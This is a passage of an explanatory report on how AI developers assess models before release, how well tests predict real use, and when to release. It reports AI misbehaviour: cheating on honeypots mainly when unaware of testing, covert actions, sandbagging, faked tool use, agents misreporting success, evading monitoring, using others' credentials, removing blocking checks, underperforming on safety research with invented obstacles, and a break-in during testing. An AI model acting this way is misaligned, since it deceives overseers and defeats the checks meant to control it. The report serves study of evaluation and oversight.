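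In *Safety Cases* (2024), Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues describe four ways a developer could argue that a model is safe: it is unable to cause a disaster, outside controls would prevent one, the model is trustworthy, or credible AI advisers judge it safe. The first is the easiest to support with tests, but a Critical rating for cybersecurity largely rules it out for that risk. OpenAI must therefore rely more on controls and on the model's good behaviour, so GPT-6.2 Astra's ability to evade some monitors is more serious than it would be in a weaker model.

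A safety case can also become a formality. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board, and its safety case had missed the danger. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the people who prepared the case had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for some 30 years. An AI developer that wants to meet a launch date is similarly tempted to assume its system is safe. A reviewer who does not answer to the launch team, and whose job is to find the weakest claim in the safety case, gives some protection against this.

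### Assessing effects on society

Tests of a model in isolation cannot show what happens when millions of people use it. *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues, 2023) proposes evaluating a system at three layers:

- Capability. Testers examine the system's outputs, for example how often it gets the news wrong.
- Human interaction. Researchers study what people do with those outputs, such as whether readers notice the errors and change their minds.
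- Systemic impact. Researchers look at the effect on institutions, the economy or the environment, such as whether voters end up worse informed.

The broadcasters' study of news answers belongs to the first layer, and the persuasion trials by Hackenburg and colleagues belong to the second. Research at the third layer is much rarer. Weidinger and colleagues found that most existing safety evaluations tested only capability, the first layer. Capability is the easiest layer to test before release because the tests need no human participants and produce results within hours.

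Irene Solaiman, Zeerak Talat and colleagues provided a list of subjects to assess in *Evaluating the Social Impact of Generative AI Systems in Systems and Society* (2023). They name seven categories that assessors can examine in the system itself:

1. Bias, stereotypes and representational harms
2. Cultural values and sensitive content
3. Unequal performance for different groups
4. Privacy and data protection
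5. Financial costs
6. Environmental costs
7. The labour of people who moderate data and content

Another five concern people and society: trustworthiness and autonomy; inequality, marginalisation and violence; concentration of authority; labour and creativity; and ecosystems and the environment.

A developer can measure some harms before launch, for instance by comparing error rates across languages or metering the electricity the system uses. Other harms depend on what employers, schools and governments do with the system. For those, assessors can run a trial with a limited group, ask experts for forecasts, or record conditions before the launch so they can detect changes afterwards.

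Developers already collect some of the evidence they would need to assess harms before release. OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 6.2 percentage points higher than GPT-6 Astra on GDPval v2, a test based on long pieces of real work in fields such as consulting, finance and design. The company presented the score as a reason to buy the model. It could also help estimate which junior staff employers might stop hiring, but it measures only what the model can do. An estimate of lost jobs would also need to account for prices, demand and how quickly firms adopt the system.

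### Why thresholds seldom cover jobs, information or trust

Leading developers' frameworks set thresholds for biological weapons and cyberattacks, and increasingly for models that escape control. The 2025 versions set none for job losses or damage to public trust, and few covered harm to public information.

OpenAI's first framework, in December 2023, tracked persuasion alongside cybersecurity, weapons and model autonomy. OpenAI removed persuasion in April 2025 and said it would address it through its rules for model behaviour, limits on using its tools for political campaigns and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. The new framework calls for tracking a capability if its risk is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and "instantaneous or irremediable".

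The last criterion tends to exclude slow harms. An epidemic or an attack on a power grid can do its damage before anyone reacts, whereas a fall in junior hiring takes years, which gives a government time to respond. Reserving the strictest checks for harms that leave no time for correction makes some sense, but slow harms can also be hard to reverse, for example if a profession stops training beginners and later runs short of experts.

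Persuasion meets at least one of OpenAI's criteria, since Hackenburg and colleagues measured it in thousands of conversations. OpenAI could point out that most of the effect they found faded within months. The company's other rules serve a different purpose from a threshold. Its ban on political campaigning, for example, restricts customers but does not require OpenAI to measure how persuasive a new model is before selling it.

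In September 2025, Google DeepMind added a threshold for harmful manipulation to its safety framework. It covers models that could systematically change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations and cause severe harm. A framework from the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the consultancy Concordia AI also treats persuasion and manipulation as a risk to test. These examples suggest that a threshold for persuasion is possible, though it is harder to draw a line for changed beliefs than for a working weapon.

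### What the law requires

Until recently, developers assessed their models only because they had promised to. Europe and California now impose some duties, and the White House has obtained promises from six companies.

| | EU Code of Practice (2025) | California's SB 53 (2025) | White House accord (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Signatories whose general-purpose models pose systemic risk under the AI Act | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, with extra duties if annual revenue exceeds $500 million | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI |
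| What they must do | Identify, test and limit severe risks, and decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable | Publish a report with each new model; large developers must also publish and follow a framework for catastrophic risk | Set up internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee |
| Who sees the assessment | The EU's AI Office receives a full report | The public sees a summary; the state receives summaries on internal use | Depends on the company and its auditor |
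| Force | Voluntary way to meet binding duties in the AI Act | Fines of up to $1 million per violation | Voluntary |

The EU code has the most detailed requirements. Every signatory must assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Signatories must also look for other severe risks, including risks to fundamental rights and to society as a whole. They must generally use independent outside evaluators, unless they can show that the model is as safe as one already assessed or they cannot find anyone qualified. A company that refuses to sign must still comply with the AI Act, which allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

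California's law is narrower. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The harm must come from certain causes, such as a model helping with a weapon, carrying out a cyberattack with no meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's control. A model that put 100,000 people out of work or misled millions of voters would not meet this definition. The law sets no minimum safety standard. It mainly requires large developers to disclose their own rules and follow them. In Illinois, SB 315 covers the same subject.

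The White House accord described in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Associated Press, 2026) cannot be enforced in court. An external auditor could be a real check if it saw the test records and published its doubts, but its usefulness will depend on terms that each company can influence.

### How developers' frameworks scored in 2025

California's law holds large developers to their own safety frameworks, so developers with weak frameworks have weaker obligations. Lily Stelling, Malcolm Murray and colleagues at SaferAI, a French non-profit, graded the frameworks of 12 companies in 2025. They used 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other dangerous industries, covering how a company identifies, analyses and reduces risks, and how it governs that process. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%.

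Almost all the companies lacked a numerical limit on the risk they would accept, a capability level at which they would pause development, and a systematic way to look for unknown risks. Without a numerical limit, a developer cannot say whether the extra $130 million of yearly damage in the earlier example is acceptable. It will also keep adding tests for disasters that have already happened if it doesn't look for unknown risks.

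SaferAI graded companies' written frameworks rather than their actual practices, so a company may test more carefully than its framework suggests, or fail to follow it. The non-profit also chose the criteria, and several companies have rewritten their frameworks since. But the strictness of the criteria doesn't fully explain the low scores, because a company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 52%.

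## How well do those assessments predict what happens afterwards?

A company that met all of SaferAI's criteria would still have to predict how a model will behave with hundreds of millions of users from how it behaved in a few thousand tests, and that prediction can be wrong even when every test result is accurate.

### What a clean result rules out

Statisticians call the earlier calculation about clean test runs the rule of three. After n independent tests without a failure, they can be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below about 3/n. A model that passes 10,000 tests could therefore still fail about 3 times in 10,000 uses.

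ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users in October 2025. If each had sent one message a week, a rate of three failures in 10,000 would have produced 240,000 failures a week, or about 34,000 a day. This is the highest number consistent with the tests, and the true number could be zero. To lower that limit to one failure a day, OpenAI would have needed about 340 million tests without a failure.

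Simulating deployment before release can miss the rarest failures, which may also be the worst. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues point out that a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations is unlikely to appear in a simulation of 1 million. The chance of missing it is about 90%. If 800 million people each had one conversation with the released model, the failure would occur about 80 times.

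The tests also have to be independent. Ten thousand rewordings of the same 50 prompts are closer to 50 tests than to 10,000. Even a varied set of tests will miss some things that users do, such as continuing one conversation for three weeks, and the failure rate in those cases may be higher than in any test.

### OpenAI's comparison of a safety test with real use

Models can also behave differently because they recognise a test. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) examined how six models, working as agents on long tasks, responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles. It compared the models' success rates in a safety test about respecting warnings with their success rates in similar situations from real use. According to Infobae, the real cases came from anonymised logs of Codex, OpenAI's coding tool.

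All six models did worse in the test than in real use, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. Most people who worry about evaluation awareness expect the opposite, that a model will behave well only when it recognizes that it is being tested.

To explain the gap, Hsu and Arnesen examined the reasoning that the models wrote out as they worked. It identified the situation as a test in 57.0% to 83.7% of test cases, depending on the model, and in 4.6% to 23.5% of real ones. Success depended heavily on what the model took the test to measure:

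| Purpose of the test, according to the model's reasoning | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Respecting warnings (correct) | 61.3% |
| Resisting malicious instructions (wrong) | 22.8% |
| All attempts | 46.1% |

Developers train agents to ignore instructions that attackers hide in web pages or files. If an agent mistakes a genuine warning for one of these instructions, it will ignore the warning and fail the test.

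The table alone does not prove that the guess caused the failure, since a better model might both guess correctly and respect more warnings. Hsu and Arnesen therefore experimentally varied what the models were told. Telling them only that the agent was under evaluation made no significant difference. Telling them the correct purpose or a wrong one changed the success rate substantially, in opposite directions.

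Hsu and Arnesen could match the test cases to real ones only approximately, so some of the gap may exist because the test cases were harder. The study covered only six models and one kind of safety test, and a model's written reasoning may not reveal everything that influences it. Outsiders cannot repeat the comparison without OpenAI's private logs.

Models that scored better on the test still tended to do better in real use, according to OpenAI's *How we measure alignment*. OpenAI could therefore have used the test to choose the safer of two models, but not to predict how often either would fail in real use.

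### Evidence that some models behave better in tests

Eight days after OpenAI's study, *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reported a result consistent with the common fear that models behave better when they think they are being tested. Claude Fable 5.2 took the forbidden shortcut in 34% of runs on a honeypot, a task that tempts a model to cheat. When peralice added a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, the rate fell to 7%. The same line barely affected the previous model, Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it.

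Peralice did this work in a couple of days, used one task for the comparison and called the findings very tentative. Other tests gave the findings some support. Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of runs across a wider set of honeypots, compared with about 30% for the next most honest model. But it also cheated on an ordinary programming task with a flawed scoring system, and some of its apparently honest answers misdescribed its code.

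An earlier experiment by OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, produced similar evidence. The researchers trained OpenAI's o3 to reason about a set of rules against deception before acting. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) reports that o3's rate of covert actions, such as withholding information, then fell from 13% to 0.4%. The Decoder's *Study cautions that monitoring chains of thought soon may no longer ensure* reports that covert actions increased when the researchers removed remarks about being in a test from the models' written reasoning, and decreased when they added such remarks. Part of the improvement may therefore occur only in tests.

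Anthropic's models are recognising tests more often. Using tools that read a model's internal activity, Anthropic linked awareness of a test to a choice the model made in 43% of the automated audit transcripts it examined for Mythos 5.2, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1. Cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that Anthropic did not say whether this awareness made the model's behaviour look better or worse, or by how much. Help Net Security notes that Anthropic also uses other evidence, including reviews of internal transcripts and outside testing. According to Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, Anthropic admits in its 2026 Risk Report that models may recognise tests more often than researchers believe.

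### What evaluation awareness does to a test result

The results for OpenAI's models and Fable 5.2 may differ because the tasks were different. In a honeypot, cheating is usually obviously wrong, so a model that recognises the test can easily choose the approved answer. In the test of warnings, a model first has to work out whether the warning is genuine, and it can get this wrong if it suspects the scene is artificial. Nobody has yet tested this explanation by giving the same models both kinds of task.

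A model that recognizes most tests can cheat far more often in use than it does in testing. Suppose a model cheats at Fable 5.2's two rates, 7% when it identifies a task as a test and 34% when it does not. If it identifies 80% of tests, the developer will measure a cheating rate of about 12%. If it mistakes 10% of real tasks for tests, it will cheat on about 31% of customers' tasks. Running ten times as many tests would make the 12% estimate more precise but would not bring it any closer to 31%.

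A model's awareness that it is being tested can make its score too high or too low, and running more tests does not reduce this error. Developers can estimate the error only by comparing test results with real use or by changing what the model is told about the test. Without such a check, a test that finds no misbehavior is weak evidence of safety. A test that does find misbehavior still shows that the model can misbehave, but not how often it will.

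A model could also deliberately underperform on dangerous-capability tests, which would make it appear less dangerous than it is. Researchers call this sandbagging. According to Anthropic's risk report, a model might do this because a human told it to, or on its own, perhaps to improve its chances of release.

### Harms that the tests left out

A developer can test only for the harms it has listed. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* finds that most organisations do not systematically list the ways people could misuse their systems. Some failures are also so odd that few people would think to list them. For example, GPT-5.1 developed a behaviour that OpenAI calls "calculator hacking", in which it used its web browser to do arithmetic while acting as if it had searched the web.

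The system also changes after release. A developer may add memory or a connection to email, and customers may connect the model to their own databases. A product with 20 optional tools has more than a million possible combinations of them, far too many to test one by one. Williams and colleagues found that the rate of a typical kind of misbehaviour varied more while one model was in use than it changed when OpenAI replaced that model with the next. Updates to the models' standing instructions may explain some of this variation, but a test before launch would have missed those updates too.

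Some effects appear only when many people use a system. One person who finds a way around a model's refusals can publish it, and thousands can copy it the same day. Grok's image output rose about 14-fold after Elon Musk shared one of its images, an increase that a tester working alone with the image editor could not have measured.

### Predictions compared with outcomes

The table compares what developers tested and expected with what happened in seven cases.

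| Case | Tested for this fault? | Foreseen? | Caught? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update, April 2025 | No | Yes, staff had discussed sycophancy | After launch, within days |
| Grok's image editing, December 2025 | X published no assessment | X had rated a related risk as low | After millions of images |
| Break-in at Hugging Face, July 2026 | Happened during a test of other skills | An escape was foreseeable, mass cooperation much less so | By Hugging Face, after two days |
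| Mythos 5's attack on a software project, July 2026 | Happened during a test of other skills | Apparently not | By AISI, within about an hour |
| GPT-6.1 Astra's unauthorised actions, September 2026 | Yes | Yes | Before release, which OpenAI cancelled |
| GPT-6.2 Astra's weak refusals on DNA orders, November 2026 | Yes, by SecureBio | Yes | Before release, and OpenAI corrected it |
| GPT-6.2 Astra's incomplete reports, November 2026 | Yes | Yes | Before release, but OpenAI released it anyway |

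Someone had written a test for each of the three faults caught before release. Staff had also thought of the fault in the GPT-4o update, but they hadn't written a test for it. In that case, a rule requiring a test for every known risk before launch would have helped more than trying to anticipate more risks.

These cases do not give a success rate, because companies may publicise only some of the faults they catch and nobody can count failures that remain undiscovered. Predictions can also be too pessimistic, as they were for the novices who used language models in the laboratory trial.

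### Forecasts from real conversations

Williams and colleagues at OpenAI tried to make tests more like real use. They took users' conversations with an existing model, removed identifying details, cut each conversation off after one of the user's messages, and had the new model write the next reply. Another model searched these replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as sexual content or lying about tool use. The researchers used the share of bad replies as their forecast, which they could check after release.

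Researchers tested the simulation on several GPT-5 models, using about 1.3 million conversations in all. The rate of a misbehaviour changed by at least half in 13 cases, and the simulation correctly predicted whether it would rise or fall in 12 of them. OpenAI's usual test, which uses prompts that caused problems before, got seven right, about as many as guessing would.

The simulation was less successful at predicting exact rates. For GPT-5.4, it did no better overall than assuming the previous model's rates would continue, because many rates hardly changed. It did better on the rates that changed a lot. Its worst error was for calculator hacking, which it predicted in 1.7 of every 100,000 replies. The actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues attribute most of the largest errors to differences between the simulation and the real service, which engineers may be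 able to reduce.

The simulated conversations were also much harder to recognise as tests. When asked to classify transcripts, GPT-5.2 labelled about 99% to 100% of those from traditional tests as tests, compared with 5.1% of the simulated conversations and 5.4% of the real ones.

Agents are harder to simulate than chatbots because they change files and contact other computers, and letting an untested model do this on live systems could cause the harm the developer wants to predict. Williams and colleagues therefore had a second model simulate the replies of the agent's tools. At first, when a third model compared a real session with a simulated one, it mistook the simulation for the real session only 11.6% of the time. After the researchers gave the simulator a copy of the original code, records of past tool replies and read-only access to network services, the figure rose to 49.5%, close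 to the 50% expected from guessing.

Outside evaluators can use a weaker version of the method without seeing private conversations. With WildChat, a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024, the forecasts were off by a factor of 2.4 on average, compared with 1.75 with recent private data. But the WildChat conversations are old and involve little tool use, so they would be a poor guide to what a new agent might do.

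OpenAI warns that simulations do not stay realistic as models become more capable. A new model may notice an inconsistency in a simulated tool's replies that its predecessor missed, so developers have to improve the simulation with each generation and check its forecasts again after each release.

### Auditing agents and staged access

Simulations based on ordinary conversations will miss most rare failures. OpenAI therefore also uses auditing agents, which are AI systems that use a large computing budget to try to make another model misbehave. An auditing agent changes the task, watches the response and adjusts its next attempt. These audits have caught models using other people's credentials, removing checks that blocked their progress, and inventing replacements for lost records without telling the user. When an audit finds a failure that the standard tests missed, OpenAI can add a test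 for it.

An audit can show that a failure is possible, but it cannot estimate how often users will encounter that failure, because the auditing agent deliberately searches for failures. If an audit finds none, the agent may just not have been capable enough to find them.

Under staged access, a developer releases a model to a small group before a larger one. Suppose a failure occurs once in a million conversations. A suite of 10,000 tests has about a 1% chance of producing it, even if the tests are perfectly realistic. A trial with 3 million real conversations has about a 95% chance, and exposes far fewer people to the model than a full release would. The developer still has to recognise the failure when it occurs.

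OpenAI paused internal use of a model built for long tasks after incidents that its existing tests had not prevented, then used those incidents to write new tests. It found that improving the model's results on the new tests also made its behaviour safer in real use. This is some of the better evidence that tests can predict behaviour, because these tests came from real failures and OpenAI checked the results against later use.

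Staged access also has limits. OpenAI's researchers use models differently from most customers, so internal use may not reveal a fault that affects lonely teenagers or small businesses. A trial of a few weeks will also miss harms that develop slowly. Internal use can also put outsiders at risk, as happened to Hugging Face.

### Monitoring and incident reporting after release

Some failures will occur only in real use, so developers also need to look for them there. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, studied 8,600 real sessions with coding agents for the research lab Transluce. In about 2% of sessions, an agent seriously misrepresented its success, for instance by saying it had converted a set of tests when it had deleted one it could not convert. Agents also made severe attempts to evade monitoring in about 2% of sessions. By the rule of three, 150 realistic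 tests would very probably reveal a failure this common. The sessions came from a public collection and Transluce's own work, so the rate among all users may differ.

Monitors can miss failures that nobody designed them to find. OpenAI's researchers noticed that GPT-6 Astra abandoned working solutions and reported imaginary obstacles when they gave it safety research, but the company's monitors had not flagged this as misalignment. In a later test, the model completed about 10% of the required items when OpenAI described a task as safety research, and 16% when it described a matching task as capabilities work. Thezvi, in *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, considers this extremely alarming. Marcus Williams, one of the researchers behind the simulation study, replied that OpenAI had no evidence that the model was underperforming strategically. He thought it might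 find such tasks suspicious but avoid refusing them openly.

Companies can learn from each other's findings only if they share them. OpenAI introduced a framework for publishing "misalignment reports" and disclosed six incidents with it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI reveals more instances of concerning AI model behaviors during testing*. In one, an agent had to list large lakes and cite a web page. It could not provide the citation, so it uploaded its own answer to the internet and cited that. OpenAI said it had been publishing such reports less often than it wanted.

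A report can also show that a problem affects more than one developer, as OpenAI's disclosure of the Hugging Face break-in did. Aviation has long used such reports. American pilots have been able to report safety problems confidentially to a NASA programme since 1976, so investigators can learn from near misses as well as crashes.

When companies report incidents voluntarily, they decide what the public learns and when. California's SB 53 requires developers of frontier models to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury. But the law counts a loss of control as a critical incident only if it causes death or bodily injury, so it might not have required OpenAI to report the break-in at Hugging Face, which harmed computers and data but injured nobody.

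## Is it better to release early and correct, or to wait?

Some faults appear only in real use, so a developer that waits until it has found them all will never release anything. Releasing at once reveals these faults sooner but exposes users and other people to the harm they cause. The best time to release lies between these extremes and depends mainly on how much more the developer could learn by waiting and whether anyone could reverse the harm.

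### The case for releasing early

If an AI medical assistant would prevent 100 deaths a month by spotting dangerous drug combinations, delaying its release by three months would result in about 300 preventable deaths. Those deaths would look like ordinary medical errors, and nobody would blame the delay for them. A company or regulator that fears blame is therefore likely to give them too little weight.

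Early release also exposes faults that the developer's tests missed. OpenAI launched its sycophantic GPT-4o update without a test for sycophancy, and users noticed the problem within days.

A series of small releases may be easier for society to absorb than one large jump. OpenAI calls this approach iterative deployment. Sam Altman and Jakub Pachocki also argue, in the essay quoted by the Los Angeles Times, that the future will be safer if many people have access to powerful AI, because more people can then help build defences. But people need time to adapt between releases. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and GPT-6.2 Astra two and a half months later, in November, which is too little time for most schools to rewrite their exams.

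A cautious developer may also lose its customers to a careless one. *Self-Regulation Meets the Open-Weight Problem* raises the possibility that Chinese open-weight models will keep improving until American companies' precautions are "hopeless and indeed counterproductive". If customers switch to an equally dangerous model, a delay costs the careful company money and protects nobody. This argument against waiting is much weaker if the rival's model is less capable, or if the rival is willing to wait too.

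### The case for waiting

OpenAI could restore the previous version of GPT-4o, but correcting a model after release cannot reverse harms such as deaths. Waiting also keeps more choices open, because a developer that holds a model back can still release it later, while one that has published the weights cannot take them back. Economists call the benefit of keeping a choice open option value, and it is largest when the developer expects to learn something important soon.

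Consent is a separate reason to wait. Customers can decide that an assistant is worth its risks, but the women whose photographs Grok altered made no such decision and got nothing in return. Supporters of early release can reply that the patients in the medical example did not consent to the delay either. That is true, but most people see a moral difference between injuring a stranger and being slow to help one. The consent argument is therefore stronger against releasing a model that helps fraudsters than against releasing one whose faults affect only its willing users.

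A delay is useful only if somebody uses the time to test the model or prepare for it. Otherwise, three months of waiting postpones the harm and the benefits equally.

### A rule for timing a release

Waiting m months is worthwhile when:

p × d × H > m × B

- p is the chance that the model has a serious flaw.
- d is the chance that the developer would find and fix the flaw by waiting.
- H is the harm the flaw would otherwise do.
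- B is the benefit of having the model available for a month.

Suppose a model has a 5% chance of having a flaw that makes fraud much easier, and waiting two months would give the developer a 40% chance of fixing it. If the model's benefits are worth $100 million a month, waiting would cost $200 million. If the model is a hosted service, the developer might notice the fraud and withdraw the model after $1 billion of damage. Waiting would then prevent an average of 5% × 40% × $1 billion = $20 million of harm, which is less than the $200 million it would cost, so the developer should release the model now.

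If the developer publishes the weights instead, criminals can use their copies for years. Suppose they do $20 billion of damage. Waiting would then prevent an average of $400 million of harm, twice what it costs. The probability of a flaw and the quality of the testing are the same in both cases, but H is 20 times as large because nobody can withdraw the model.

Testing usually finds the most problems in its first weeks, so the developer should apply the rule to each extra month separately. The table shows this for the open-weight model, again with invented numbers.

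| Month of waiting | Chance of having fixed the flaw by the end of it | Extra harm prevented, on average | Benefit lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | $250 million | $100 million |
| 2 | 40% | $150 million | $100 million |
| 3 | 48% | $80 million | $100 million |
| 4 | 52% | $40 million | $100 million |

The developer should release after two months. A four-month delay, taken as a whole, would still pass the rule, since it prevents $520 million of harm at a cost of $400 million, but the third and fourth months cost more than the harm they prevent.

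A small change in p, which nobody knows well, can change the answer. If p were 1% instead of 5%, two months of waiting would prevent only $80 million of harm, and even the open-weight model should come out at once. A company will also tend to release too early if it counts its own lost sales as B but only the damages it expects to pay as H. Its lost sales are not a loss to the public if they go to a rival with an equally good product.

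### Three economic models and their disagreement

Economists have studied the same question for whole economies, and their conclusions differ sharply. Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, recommend gradual adoption. In their model, each sector can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may have disastrous uses, and some sectors would then be unable to switch back. For example, schools that have reorganised their teaching around chatbots may be unable to give them up. Waiting helps society learn about the risk, because each year without a disaster is evidence that one is less likely.

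Acemoglu and Lensman's worked example starts with a 20% chance that a new technology is disastrous. If it is, the disaster takes 20 years to arrive on average, and half of the sectors using the technology cannot go back to the old one. After 20 years without a disaster, the chance that the technology is disastrous has fallen to about 8%, and after 40 years to about 3%. The sectors where a disaster would do the least damage should switch first. If the new technology grows at 2.6% a year, compared with 2% for the old one, their formula implies that no sector should switch for about 18 years, and that all should have switched after roughly 40.

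If the new technology grows at 3.8% instead, the first sectors should switch sooner, after about nine years, but the last should wait almost 60. A more capable technology would do more damage in a disaster. Its benefits also lie further in the future, so a short delay gives up relatively little of them.

These long waits depend heavily on how slowly society learns. If a disaster took two years to appear on average instead of 20, adoption would be complete in about 12 years under the same formula at 2.6% growth. Acemoglu and Lensman also find that private companies adopt too quickly when they bear only part of the damage. They suggest keeping the technology out of the most dangerous sectors until the risk has fallen.

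*How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) instead assumes that society can discover the harm only by using the technology, and that wider use makes discovery more likely. Suppose AI brings a benefit of 1 in each of two periods but has a 40% chance of also doing damage of 3 in each. Its expected value per period is 1 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.2, so a government that could learn nothing would reject it. But if the government adopts AI fully in the first period, it will know by the second whether AI is harmful, and can keep it if it is safe or drop it if not. There is a 60% chance that AI is safe and brings a benefit of 1 in the second period. The expected total is therefore −0.2 + 0.6 = 0.4, so adopting AI in the first period is worthwhile.

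If the government could not drop AI, it would lose another 2 in the second period after a bad result. The total would then be −0.2 + 0.6 − 0.8 = −0.4, so it should not adopt AI fully. Even so, Gans finds that an only slightly pessimistic government may want to start with limited use to learn.

In *The AI Dilemma* (Jones, 2024), society has to decide how long to keep using a technology that makes people richer but might kill everyone, and nobody learns anything about the risk. The Digital Speaker's *AI* summarises an example in which AI raises growth to 10% a year and carries a 1% yearly risk of catastrophe. In that example, people might accept a one-in-three chance of catastrophe in exchange for incomes about 50 times as high.

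The result comes from comparing the gain from one more year of AI with the risk. Suppose people value a year of life at six times their annual consumption. A 1% risk of losing that year is then as bad for them as losing 6% of their consumption. AI offers a 10% gain, so they continue. As they get richer, life becomes more valuable relative to extra consumption. If a given percentage increase in income always brings the same satisfaction, the ratio reaches ten after 40 years. The risk then equals the gain, and they stop. By that point incomes are about 55 times as high, and the chance that the catastrophe has happened is 33%.

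If satisfaction from extra income fades faster, people should stop much sooner. Under another common assumption about how it fades, they would stop after about four and a half years, having accepted a risk of about 4%. Jones also finds that people should tolerate more risk if AI lengthens lives, because they would be trading one risk of death for another.

The three models disagree because they make different assumptions about learning and reversal:

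| Model | How society learns about the harm | Can it stop using AI if things go wrong? | What it should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu and Lensman | By waiting | Often not | Adopt gradually, safest sectors first |
| Gans | By using AI | Depends on the case | Adopt quickly if it can reverse course, otherwise more cautiously |
| Jones | It does not learn | Not after the catastrophe | Continue only while extra income is worth the risk |

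For a particular harm, evidence can settle part of this disagreement. Researchers could study, without releasing anything, whether language models helped novices in a laboratory, so waiting for such a trial makes sense. Gans accepts that laboratory tests work well for many products but thinks they work less well when a system changes people's behaviour. For example, a chatbot's effect on loneliness over several years is harder to test this way. OpenAI's simulations of real conversations let developers learn some of this before release, which strengthens the case for waiting a few weeks to run them.

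Jones's model applies to very few individual releases, because most carry no measurable risk of extinction. Its results also depend on fragile calculations. An extension of the model, *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk'*, originally contained a coding error in its section on pauses. The corrected version, from August 2025, finds that some pauses are worthwhile.

### How reversible a hosted model is

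Because Fable 5 was a hosted model, the US government could order Anthropic to suspend it in June 2026. Such an order takes effect within hours, but it also stops every product that other companies have built on the model.

A model can be harder to withdraw once users are attached to it. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Some users said they had lost a friend, others a working partner they relied on. Within days OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying customers. It retired the model from ChatGPT in February 2026, when by its own account only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. Given ChatGPT's size, that could still be several hundred thousand people.

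GPT-4o is the model at issue in most of the lawsuits over suicide and delusions, so its six extra months may have harmed people, though nobody has shown whether they did. Suddenly removing a model might also distress the people who depend on it most. A model is easiest to withdraw in its first few days, before users have built habits or businesses around it, so developers should look hardest for faults then.

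### Open weights and marginal risk

A developer that publishes weights gives up even this limited ability to reverse course. For example, Stability AI's early partners and users had spread the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5 widely before researchers found it could produce child sexual abuse material. According to Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek*, the model was later taken down but still circulates. Limiting downloads to approved people may not help for long. In early 2023, Meta offered its LLaMA model only to researchers, and someone leaked the weights online about a week later.

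Open weights also bring benefits that a hosted service cannot fully match. A hospital can run the model on its own computers without sending patients' records to another company. Researchers can repeat an experiment years later, even if the developer no longer offers the model. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) adds that open weights let more people decide how a model should behave and can increase competition among the companies that build on it.

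They judge an open model by its marginal risk, meaning what it adds to the risk from existing technology. An assessor has to work through six steps:

1. Describe the threat, including who would carry it out and how.
2. Estimate the risk that exists without open models.
3. List the existing defences.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk.
5. Consider how easily people could defend against the addition.
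6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies of misuse against these steps and found six of them incomplete. They then applied the steps to two threats. They judged the marginal risk low for software that finds security flaws, because attackers already had such tools and defenders could use the same models. They judged it considerable for fake intimate images, because people can adapt an open image generator to depict a particular person, run it on a laptop and easily remove its safeguards.

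Kapoor and colleagues' judgement about security flaws dates from February 2024 and now looks too reassuring, though they had expected the answer to change as models improved. In October 2026, CrowdStrike said that hackers had used DeepSeek's model to attack organisations in 14 countries (Ding and Anderson, *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*, 2026). This is evidence of misuse, but not of how much the model helped, because the hackers might have managed with other tools.

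The think tank CNAS (2026) argues that governments should judge Chinese models by what they can do, and not only by how far they trail American ones. A model can be a year behind the leaders and still help someone attack a hospital. A hospital deciding how much protection to buy should therefore consider the total risk from every model. Marginal risk, the risk added by one more release, is more useful to a developer deciding whether to release a model. But Kapoor and colleagues say their marginal risk framework cannot settle that decision alone, because it leaves out the benefits of release and any risks nobody has thought of.

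### How far open models trail closed ones

Chan and colleagues cite an estimate that open models catch up with closed ones in four months. If that is right, the last two months of a closed developer's six-month delay protect almost nobody. The research group Epoch AI had estimated an average lag of about three months in October 2025.

Both figures describe general ability, and the lag for a particular dangerous skill may be longer or shorter. Hogue-Spears wrote in *China’s “Mythos moment” is coming* that no Chinese company had yet released a model in the class of Mythos 5, although Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K3 scored near the top on coding tests. *Self-Regulation Meets the Open-Weight Problem* describes the Chinese open models as roughly as "dangerous" as the American ones that the US government had delayed. To resolve this disagreement, testers would have to compare the models on each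 dangerous skill, with their safeguards removed.

The developer of the strongest open model cannot justify releasing it by pointing to what others have already published, because the release gives everyone a new ability.

### DeepSeek's conditions for publishing weights

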